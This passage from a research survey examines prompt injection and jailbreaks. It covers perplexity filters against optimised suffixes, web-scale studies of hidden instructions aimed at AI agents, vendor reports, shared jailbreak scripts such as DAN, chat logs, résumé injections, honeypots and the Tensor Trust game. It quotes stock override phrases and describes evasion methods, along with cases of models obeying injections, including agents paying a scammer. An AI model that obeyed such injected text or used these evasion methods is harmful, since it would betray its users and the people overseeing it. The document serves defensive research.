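A person can write these templates without optimisation or any knowledge of the model. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) calls them heuristic attacks, to distinguish them from injections whose separator comes from a gradient search. One optimised attack, Universal, searches for a single separator that will work between any data and any instruction. Another, NeuralExec, optimises both a separator and a suffix.

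### How a perplexity filter works

The strangeness of GCG's suffixes suggests an obvious defence. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity turns these into one number for a text of N tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it. A *whole-prompt filter* flags an input if its overall perplexity is above a threshold.

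Suppose a request has 20 readable tokens with a perplexity of 20, and the attacker adds a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000. The formula averages logarithms, so the overall perplexity is the square root of 20 × 5,000, or about 316. A filter with a threshold of 100 would flag it. If the attacker puts 200 readable tokens in front of the same suffix, the overall perplexity drops to about 33 and the filter misses it.

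A *windowed filter* avoids this problem by scoring short stretches of text separately and flagging the input if any stretch scores above the threshold. A window over the suffix still scores 5,000, however much ordinary text surrounds it. But one odd phrase is enough to get a long, harmless message flagged.

Jain and colleagues tested both filters, using windows of 10 tokens. They set each filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's requests without suffixes. On five open models, the filters caught essentially every GCG prompt. They also flagged harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a set for testing how helpful models are. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of these on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. Liu and colleagues instead suggested setting the threshold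 so that the filter flags no more than, say, 1% of clean data.

An *n-gram filter* replaces the language model with a table of counts. For *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025), Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text. They set the filter's perplexity threshold at 38,276 to let 99.9% of ordinary text through. To get a token's probability, the filter divides the number of times it follows the previous token by the number of times the previous token occurs, with one added to each pair's count so that new pairs don't get a probability of zero. It then computes perplexity from these probabilities in a rolling window of eight tokens. The filter is fast, and an operator can see which pair caused an alarm. Its threshold can't be compared with those of the other filters, because a model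 that looks back only one token gives almost all text a higher perplexity.

### False alarms and the length of a prompt

Alon and Kamfonas measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, on a much wider range of harmless text. They compared about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including conversations, exam-style questions and requests for code, with 1,407 prompts made with GCG. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200, not counting those that still had the search's starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks.

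Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These high-scoring prompts were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English. Any such filter has trouble with very short texts, because the first tokens have little context to make them predictable and there are few later tokens to bring the average down.

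Alon and Kamfonas noticed that many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were very short. A GCG prompt never is, because it contains a complete request and a suffix, so length could separate the two groups. They trained a classifier made of decision trees on two numbers, perplexity and length in tokens. They compared it with plain thresholds using the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct and gives more weight to the share of attacks caught.

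| Method | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The gap between the columns comes from a small group of jailbreaks that people wrote for GPT-4. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set and none of the 23 written by people. Its overall detection rate was 93% only because nearly all of the attacks were GCG attacks. With equal numbers of each kind, it would have caught about 49%.

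### What the filter detects

Jailbreaks written by people passed the filters because they read like ordinary text. For the same reason, an instruction override with a perplexity of 20 passes both the whole-prompt filter and the windowed one, wherever it appears in the input. Jain and colleagues set their thresholds so that every plain request in AdvBench would also pass. A perplexity filter can pass a request for help with a crime and flag a harmless line of code, because it detects a by-product of one search method rather than an attacker's intent.

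A search can also avoid producing such improbable text. Jain and colleagues added a reward for low perplexity to GCG's loss, but the attack stopped working before it could reliably pass the windowed filter. Boreiko and colleagues had more success by allowing only swaps that passed their n-gram filter. Across ten models, GCG's average success rate fell only from 28% to 24%. The rate for PRS, which tries random swaps inside a handwritten template and needs no gradient, fell from 89% to 82%. The filter still made attacks somewhat harder, but a suffix evidently doesn't have to be extremely improbable to work.

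Some detectors check for a more direct sign of an injection. In *known-answer detection*, which Liu and colleagues included in their benchmark, the detector asks a language model to repeat a secret string of random characters and ignore the text that follows, which is the data being checked. If the model fails to repeat the string, it has probably followed an instruction in the data. This method can detect an override even when its text is readable, but it makes less sense for messages a user types, because those are supposed to contain instructions.

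## What instructions do people hide in web pages for AI systems?

Website owners use injection templates very similar to the ones researchers wrote to test models. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). Most were short, readable orders copied from a few templates, and many came from site owners who didn't want AI companies to use their pages. Google and several security companies also reported much the same style of attack in 2026, but they disagree about how dangerous it is.

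### How the search worked

Most of the pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of its October 2025 snapshot, which took 50 parallel workers about four weeks. Classifiers and perplexity filters would have been too slow for so many pages, so they searched for fixed phrases. They collected known phrases from papers, company reports and blog posts, then swapped in alternative words, such as "commands" for "instructions", until they had 3,963 phrases. They also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet and can find servers that no web page links to.

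The search produced 31,206 matches. Many were in tutorials or news articles that quoted a phrase to explain it, so two reviewers checked the matches, grouping those with the same surrounding text and page structure and labelling each group together. They kept a match if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system. But they automatically accepted every match in an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. This rule is reasonable, because there is no ordinary reason for a header to contain "ignore previous instructions", but about half of the confirmed cases depend on it.

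| Source | Matches | Confirmed | Hosts with a confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 155 |

Only the Common Crawl figures show how common these instructions are, because the researchers retrieved only matching pages from Censys and Shodan. The 12,075 cases were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across such a page about every four months. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, however, describes the open web as filling up with traps for AI agents.

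Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, and the true rate is higher because a phrase search misses some cases. The count leaves out instructions in images, most of those in other languages or in disguised wording, and anything behind a login. A site could also show an ordinary page to Common Crawl and a different one to AI agents. Agents don't read pages at random, so the rate they encounter may differ from the rate across the crawl.

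### A few templates and many copies

The 15,387 instructions follow 363 templates, and 54 of these cover 95% of cases. The most common one tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers. It appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Other common templates ask for a story or an editorial on some topic, or tell the model to stop with an error.

These counts reflect copying more than the number of people who chose each template. Four of the ten most common templates appear on only one host each, where a single site owner put the same text on hundreds of pages. Another template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, and a header named X-LLM appears on 1,017. The two are probably the same thing, and one hosting company or piece of software most likely added the header to all of these hosts. If so, a single decision accounts for about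 half of the 2,042 hosts in the study.

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting the 54 common templates. A filter that recognised only those would catch most of the copies but miss the other 309 templates, 144 of which appeared just once.

The instructions also tend to stay online for a long time. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

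### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by purpose. The table adds up to more than 15,387 because an instruction can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
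| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all of the disruptive instructions ask for garbage, such as random numbers or the word "cabbage" five million times. Only 157 try to make the system run a damaging command, such as one that deletes files or database tables. The 13 attempts at theft target things like the system prompt or secret keys. Not all of these are serious crime, since one asks the model to email its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese.

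In about 81% of cases on Common Crawl, the site's own operator hid the instructions, rather than an outsider tampering with the page. Another 18% of cases involved material that a site hosts for others, such as job adverts, and 2% involved comments and other user posts.

Many site operators used hidden instructions to defend themselves. Some forbade AI companies to train on the page or reuse personal details, and others tested for bots. One job advert told AI assistants to begin any application with "I AM A BOT", which would expose applicants who let an AI apply for them. Another instruction was to request a particular web page and include the visiting model's name and the sum of two numbers. An ordinary crawler would ignore this, so a request with the correct sum shows the site operator that a language model is visiting.

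Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but many hosts combine the two. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive instructions and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 had both. One notice tells the model to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. The random numbers are evidently meant to spoil the data for scrapers. But an agent that obeyed would still fail its user, so it is hard to decide whether a test set should label such text as an attack.

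Instructions meant to promote something are less common but closer to ordinary fraud. Some tell the model to treat the page as the only authoritative source on its subject or to write a positive review. Others target software that screens job applicants. One tells it to give a candidate 10 out of 10 in every category and take five points off everyone else.

### Why nearly all of them are overrides

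Khodayari and colleagues searched mainly for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", and 99% of the instructions they found try to replace the model's task with another one. They conclude that defenders should concentrate on detecting these overrides first. But their search terms made the high share almost inevitable, so the result shows that people use plain overrides on the web without showing how often they use something else.

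Microsoft (2026) found a kind of injection that this search would probably have missed. Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their pages. Clicking it opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in that asks it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations. In links from 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts like this from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Free tools for making these buttons are available online.

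None of the button prompts that Microsoft quotes tells the assistant to ignore anything. They also reach the assistant as part of the user's message, so a detector that checks only web content wouldn't examine them. Microsoft was looking specifically for attempts to influence the assistant's memory, so its sample can't show how common overrides are either.

Khodayari and colleagues also found jailbreak-style language, which claims to lift a model's restrictions, in 43% of their cases. They had a language model propose this label for 289 templates, then rejected it for 104 of them by hand. The label describes an instruction's wording, so it doesn't mean that the person who wrote the instruction wanted forbidden content. About 60% of the instructions with this label asked for garbage output.

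### Where the instructions are, and whether a model reads them

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display. More than half were in headers, and others were in code comments or in data written for search engines. The rest were in ordinary page elements, where people often hid them by using tiny type, matching the text colour to the background or placing another element on top.

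Text that a person can't see may still reach a model. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, made a fake council page about bin collections and hid six instructions in it. AI tools often use a program that extracts the text from a page and ignores its styling. Four of the instructions came through this extraction looking like ordinary sentences, including white text on a white background and a block that the page's code hid from view. The extractor dropped the other two, which were in a comment in the page's code and in an image description.

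Saxton tested only his own system, but the result shows why it matters where in a page an instruction is hidden. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 instructions, 56% of them in headers or comments, which an extractor like Saxton's would leave out. Many of these instructions may therefore never reach the systems they are meant for.

Some agents read HTTP headers. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a report from the security company Signals Corps, examined headers from 217 million responses in Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. Nearly all of the 7,959 sites with a header aimed at AI systems were pointing agents to another resource, such as a guidance file. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

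Khodayari and colleagues found injections in the headers of about 1,640 hosts, which is compatible with Andrews's result. Only 179 of the hosts they found through Common Crawl had any injection written by the site's operator, so at least 1,461 of the 1,640 must have come from Censys or Shodan, which Andrews didn't use.

### Do models follow the instructions?

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct injected prompts at random, along with one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer and found that the model had followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

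| Format | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text followed 8% of the instructions, which was the highest rate. Larger and closed models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% in that format.

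The researchers attribute the difference between formats to clues in the page's structure. In HTML, a model can see that an instruction is inside a comment or a hidden element, which makes it look suspicious. Without the HTML, the instruction looks like part of the article.

Some of the difference arises because many pages in HTML or raw form were too long for some models to process. But excluding the failed trials raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for raw responses, so most of the gap remains. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. A short instruction may have less effect when thousands of lines of code surround it, and a browser snapshot may omit hidden text, so the model would never see the instruction.

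Closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of trials and small models in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

A well-designed instruction may succeed even if the average one rarely does. "Return random numbers" has nothing to do with summarising a page, but a criminal can write an instruction that fits the agent's task. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a fake documentation page for a Python library. The scammer used hidden text and data written for search engines to tell coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a licence key for $3, which would have gone to the scammer. The security company tested the page on an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money. Four of the 26 models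 it tested made the payment.

The two tests measured different things, so the 15% of models that paid can't be compared directly with the 1.6% of trials above. Zscaler's test still shows that a technically simple injection can work on some models. The user's wording can also affect whether a model obeys. Andrews found that three Claude models ignored test instructions in headers by default, but obeyed in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

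### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. It first looked for popular phrases such as "if you are an AI". Its Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by purpose and by whether it was out of place in the document, and people reviewed its classifications.

Google found many pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the tone of a conversation. Some site owners asked AI systems to add useful context when summarizing their pages, and some businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Other sites tried to keep AI agents away. One directed agents to a page that streams endless text, presumably to waste their resources.

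Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google didn't find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used this research on a large scale.

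That agrees with Khodayari and colleagues' 13 cases of attempted theft, but both searches started from familiar phrases and could easily have missed an advanced attack that didn't use those phrases. The searches also covered only public pages. Someone who wanted to attack one company's agent might send it an email instead, which no web crawl would record.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the number of cases, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers use AI to reduce their costs. This is plausible, but a rise over three months is weak evidence for it.

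### Pages that only discuss injection

Google reports that a simple phrase search mostly finds harmless text, such as research papers and educational posts. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their matches from Common Crawl, or about 70% excluding matches in headers, all of which they accepted.

A detector that relies on such phrases would have the same trouble when an agent reads about security. Even a genuine instruction to AI systems can be harmless. For example, an article by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins with an instruction for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

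### What security companies report

The article by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 and *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Forcepoint's Sewani, describe attacks found in data that the two companies collect. Both companies sell products that block such attacks, so they benefit if the threat looks serious. Both say that attackers are actively using injections as weapons.

In December 2025, Unit 42 found a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, apparently meant to make an automated reviewer approve the advert. Some were plain text hidden with styling. Others were in several languages, or were encoded and decoded only after the page had loaded. One was a syntax-based attack that closed a block of JSON early and added a false record that the advert had passed validation.

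This scammer put more work into evasion than someone who copies a line about random numbers, but the techniques were well known. Whoever wrote the page had even labelled them in the code, with notes like "basic injection" beside a layer of invisible text. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a real ad reviewer. Much of its list of 22 techniques seems to come from this one page, so the list shows which techniques attackers can combine, but not how they usually work.

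Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by its author's apparent goal, without considering whether the attack could work. An HTML comment with an instruction to delete a database is therefore rated "critical", even if no AI system that reads the page has access to a database. In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data, but it doesn't say how many injections it counted.

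Sewani found ten cases by searching for four phrases, including "ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM". Several look like protests or jokes. One is a copyright notice containing an instruction for the model to write a poem about corn instead of answering. Sewani calls this a denial-of-service attack. Another is a request for AI systems to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows". Sewani says every case ends with an AI system carrying out a real action, but gives no example of a system that did.

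Sewani also takes repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Copying is a simpler explanation, since anyone can paste a line they have seen elsewhere. Khodayari and colleagues examined far more repeated text and found no evidence of coordination.

Zscaler presents stronger evidence of organised crime. It linked the payment scam it reported to ten code repositories under one account, each leading to a similar fake site. One of these sites, which tries to make AI agents buy running shoes, is also among Unit 42's examples.

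### Why the percentages don't match

The studies looked in different places and for different things, and only some of them give a total.

| Study | Where it looked | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts |
| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | Categories and a trend, no counts |
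| Andrews | Headers in a tenth of one Common Crawl snapshot | 30 sites with injection attempts |
| Unit 42 | Its own detections | 12 cases, and percentages without a total |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's detections | 10 cases |
| Microsoft | Links in email traffic over 60 days | 50 prompts from 31 companies |

The sources disagree most clearly about how many injections are visible. Unit 42 reports that 37.8% were in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 as visible, or 1.5% of their total. Headers explain part of this difference, because they made up half of Khodayari and colleagues' cases and Unit 42 doesn't list them among its delivery methods. But even without headers, Khodayari and colleagues' visible share is only about 3%.

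The rest probably comes from how each study defines "hidden". Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below the usual accessibility standard, although people can often read such text. They also counted text outside the visible part of the browser window. If they didn't scroll down, this would include ordinary text at the bottom of a page, where Unit 42 found two of the examples it calls visible. The finding that 70% of instructions were in places browsers never display is therefore more reliable than the broader estimate that 87% were hidden.

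The two studies also label techniques differently. Both include the request to ignore all previous instructions and print "cabbage" five million times. Khodayari and colleagues count it as an override, while Unit 42 calls it social engineering, a label it gives to 85.2% of its cases. Unit 42 has no separate category for overrides, so a reader can't tell how many it found.

Unit 42 also puts 7.0% of its cases under "JSON/syntax injection". These cases are evidence that people use syntax-based attacks on real web pages, but we can't estimate how common the attacks are from this figure, because Unit 42 gives no total and doesn't explain how it selected the pages. Some of these attacks also contain plain instructions. One example hides a marker that imitates the start of an administrator's session, and Unit 42 lists it as both syntax injection and social engineering.

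None of these studies reports an optimised suffix on a web page. But searching for readable phrases is a poor way to find one, so we can infer little from this result about how rare they are.

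## What attacks do people send directly to chatbots, agents and model servers?

People who attack a chatbot directly mostly write readable text, as the website owners did, but their text is often much longer. The best-known jailbreaks are role-play scripts of several hundred words that users copy from one another. Job applicants who try to trick screening software mostly hide keywords rather than instructions. Strangers who find an unprotected model server mostly check whether it works. These findings come from very different kinds of record, and each kind is more likely to capture certain attackers.

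### Jailbreaks shared in online communities

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users of those sites had tagged them that way. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt.

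Shen and colleagues looked for families of copied jailbreaks by counting the character edits that separated each pair and linking the similar pairs. They found 131 clusters, of which only 11 had nine or more prompts. The oldest and most widespread began with DAN, short for "do anything now", which tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. The cluster's most typical prompt gives the character ten tokens and takes away five for each refusal.

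Prompts in a later cluster averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN cluster, because their writers combined several tricks. These prompts open with an instruction override and claim that ChatGPT is in "developer mode". They then say that the model has no information about this mode because its training data ends in 2021, and order it to make up any answer it doesn't have. Prompts in other clusters ask for two replies from opposing characters, or set the request inside a fictional world.

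Most clusters disappeared quickly. The small ones lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts, while the large ones lasted 208 days and involved 24. The DAN cluster circulated for 276 days. These figures measure the time between the first and last posts, not how long people kept using a prompt.

Exact copies also stopped working well. When Shen and colleagues tested the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. A detector that only recognises the original wording could miss these altered prompts.

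People post jailbreaks that others can reuse, so forums contain few of the one-off rewordings that someone might try in a single conversation. Forums also lack prompts that people keep private. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts publicly, and one cluster of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Each post also counts only once, however many people use the prompt.

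In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people rated jailbreaks, to estimate how often each jailbreak was used. They assumed that half of users choose prompts in proportion to total votes and the other half choose the prompts gaining votes fastest. In their simulation, the most popular jailbreak changed several times during 2023. This is a sensible way to add frequencies to a list of jailbreaks, but nobody has checked the assumed split against real use.

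Piet and colleagues also reviewed the public version of Shen and colleagues' dataset, which is larger than the 1,405 jailbreaks in the paper. They kept only about 900 of the 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks, because they wanted only prompts that work with any harmful request. Many of the rest were long role-plays meant to produce one explicit story, and some of those are still jailbreaks in the ordinary sense. Others were harmless, or were notes telling users how to use a prompt.

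In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered a more recent but much smaller collection of 198 attacks that people shared online between January and May 2025. When they tested these on nine commercial models, psychological manipulation worked better than technical exploits. They chose the attacks using keywords and a language model's judgement of relevance, so the collection can't show which kinds were most common.

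### Jailbreaks in chat logs

Chat logs record what people sent, including failed attempts. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online, and the researchers counted how often the seven most prominent ones appeared.

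| Prompt | Occurrences | Users | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71% |

The DAN jailbreak had the most users, but the Narotica jailbreak was sent most often, about 18 times per user on average. A test set that copies the mix of messages would therefore give a lot of weight to a couple of hundred Narotica users.

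As several of the names suggest, many of these users wanted erotica. In WildChat, 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic were in its sexual category. A test set that covers only weapons and fraud would miss most of these messages. The success rates also favour erotic prompts, because Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if software flagged the reply as toxic. The software might not flag a calm, accurate answer to a dangerous question.

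Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled a random sample of opening messages sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and marked 1.75% as jailbreaks. To save work, they counted messages with very low automatic toxicity scores as harmless without reading them. Jailbreaks often contain innocent-looking text, so the true share could be somewhat higher. The sample covers only the first two weeks after Vicuna's release, when many visitors were probably testing its limits.

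Other counts differ mainly because researchers used different definitions.

| Log | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna demo, March–April 2023 (Lin and colleagues) | Opening messages labelled as jailbreaks | 1.75% |
| WildChat, 2023–2024 (Zhao and colleagues) | Copies of seven prompts | 0.4% of messages or 0.9% of conversations |
| WildChat sample, 2023 (Piet and colleagues) | Reusable jailbreaks | 0.3% |

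The WildChat row has two figures because Zhao and colleagues don't say whether an occurrence is a message or a conversation. The 0.3% is a minimum because Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts but read only the 1,200 that drew a toxic reply from another model, Mistral.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) reports a much higher figure. It combines six datasets, with 2.2 million conversations in total, and classifies about 5% as jailbreak attempts. It counts any conversation in which the user's text is toxic as an attempt, so it includes insults but may miss a polite request to play an unrestricted character.

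Creo and colleagues also conclude that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary conversation on measures such as vocabulary and predictability. They take this as a sign that users have reached a natural limit. Given the definition, the result mostly shows that rude conversations are about as complex as polite ones, so it doesn't conflict with the long scripts that Shen and colleagues found.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides the strongest evidence that jailbreakers don't rely on a few templates. It draws on two large chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, to list the tactics in users' jailbreaks, such as role play, coded language and denying that ethical limits apply, and groups similar ones. Even the most common groups made up only a small fraction of the total. However, it catalogues tactics, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted copies of prompts they already knew to be popular.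 Both results could be right if a few templates account for many messages and other users improvise. On web pages, too, a few templates covered most injections, while many others appeared only once.

All of these counts use conversations from 2024 or earlier, even in the papers from 2025. Newer logs exist but are harder to use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in the later part of an expanded WildChat, caused by scripts sending large numbers of nearly identical prompts for jobs like translation, so it leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards. A jailbreak rate calculated from the later data would partly depend on how many prompts those scripts sent.

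The people in these logs aren't typical either. WildChat required no account, which suits people who fear a ban, but it told users that their conversations would be published, which might deter serious criminals.

### Hidden text in résumés

Job applications offer a large sample of text from senders who had something real to gain. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that took part in the study and now uses its detectors. They looked for text that software can extract but a person can't see, such as tiny letters or white text on a white page. They then used a language model to judge whether the applicant had hidden it on purpose.

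The method flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained only hidden professional content, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advert. This content doesn't tell a model to do anything, so most of these cases aren't prompt injections in the usual sense. Applicants were already hiding text in 2019, before screening with language models was common. In the dataset with the longest history, the method flagged 0.6–0.8% of résumés from 2019 to 2023. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by late 2025.

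About 140 of the résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions, based on the published percentages. Around 60% of these combined several techniques, for example by telling the model to ignore its instructions and then recommend hiring the applicant. Another 28% simply gave an order such as "Hire Me".

Zhang and colleagues found no optimised attacks. This is better evidence than the lack of reports in the web studies, because a search for hidden text doesn't depend on familiar phrases. But it isn't conclusive. The language model could have misclassified a hidden string of gibberish as a file-conversion error, and the method would miss a string that was visible on the page.

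### Decoy servers and agents

Security researchers often set up a *honeypot*, a decoy system that records what intruders do. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) used honeypots that imitate Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, so anyone who finds a copy exposed to the internet can use it. The researchers put four decoys online for 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026. None ran a real model. Two gave only fixed replies, and the other two could also do simple sums and repeat words on request.

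The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% were only queries about what models or software version the server had. Another 1% were attempts to download, create or delete models. The remaining 19% were addressed to a model, and nearly all of these contained a prompt or a chat message.

| Type of prompt | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 31,703 | 56.8% |
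| Random strings, "ping" and similar | 7,186 | 12.9% |
| Repeat a word or number | 5,687 | 10.2% |
| Questions about the model or system | 4,148 | 7.4% |
| Greetings | 2,988 | 5.4% |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 | 3.6% |
| Reverse a string | 1,536 | 2.8% |
| Toxic requests | 19 | 0.03% |
| Everything else | 544 | 1.0% |

Most of these prompts were probably automatic checks that a working model was there. A generous estimate of prompt-level attacks is 4,305 requests, or 7.7% of the prompts and 1.5% of all traffic. This counts all the toxic requests, all the questions about the model or system, and 138 attempts to read earlier messages. The real number is lower, because the questions include many like "What model are you exactly?" Others asked for passwords or the system prompt, and one visitor told the model in French to ignore its instructions and provide the link to a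 well-known prank video.

A visitor who controls the server has little need for a jailbreak. The decoys received 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse. That may help explain why the decoys received only 19 toxic requests.

Several attacks targeted the server rather than a model's behaviour. Some visitors put file paths where a model's name should go, hoping the server would reveal cloud passwords or private keys. Others tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency. One tried to create a model whose template would add an instruction override to every user's message, telling the model to send user data to an outside address. The address was a placeholder of the kind used in documentation, so this was probably a test. A detector that reads only prompts would miss most of these attempts.

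The totals also depend heavily on a few scripts. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, or 22% of the study's traffic, while the typical visitor sent two or three. Some visitors were legitimate scanners, such as those run by Shodan and Censys.

The decoys had no model behind them, so they couldn't show what visitors would have done with one. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their servers to attack third parties, but a visitor who got a useless answer to a test question would have had no reason to stay.

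Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a more varied network of decoys, including agents and the gateways that companies put in front of models. Visitors tried to run their own models and agents at the owner's expense. Some connected ready-made hacking agents to a hijacked model, in one case to attack a live website. Others tried to exploit software flaws within a day of their announcement. These accounts fit the scanning that Elzer and colleagues recorded and suggest what may follow it. But Zenity sells security for AI agents. It also gives no counts, so we can't tell whether hijacking was routine or happened a few times.

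Neither source is much use for estimating what users send to an ordinary chatbot, because an unadvertised server with no password attracts people and programs looking for such servers.

### Contests

Contests produce many more deliberate attacks than these records contain, and the organisers know what every player was trying to achieve. In *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), an online game, each player protects a pretend bank account by instructing a language model to say "access granted" only to someone who enters a secret code. An attacker's text goes between two parts of the defender's instructions. The attacker can't see the instructions but does see the model's reply, and wins some of the defender's money if the model grants access.

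Players made 563,349 attacks, nearly half of which repeated text that somebody had already entered. Toyer and colleagues used software to sort 3,912 successful attacks into rough groups. In the largest group, with 374 attacks, players asked or ordered the model to reveal its instructions or grant access. The next two groups were 304 attacks that began with long runs of repeated characters and 221 that told the model to start with its usual rejection and then print its instructions. Another 161 changed or cancelled the earlier instructions.

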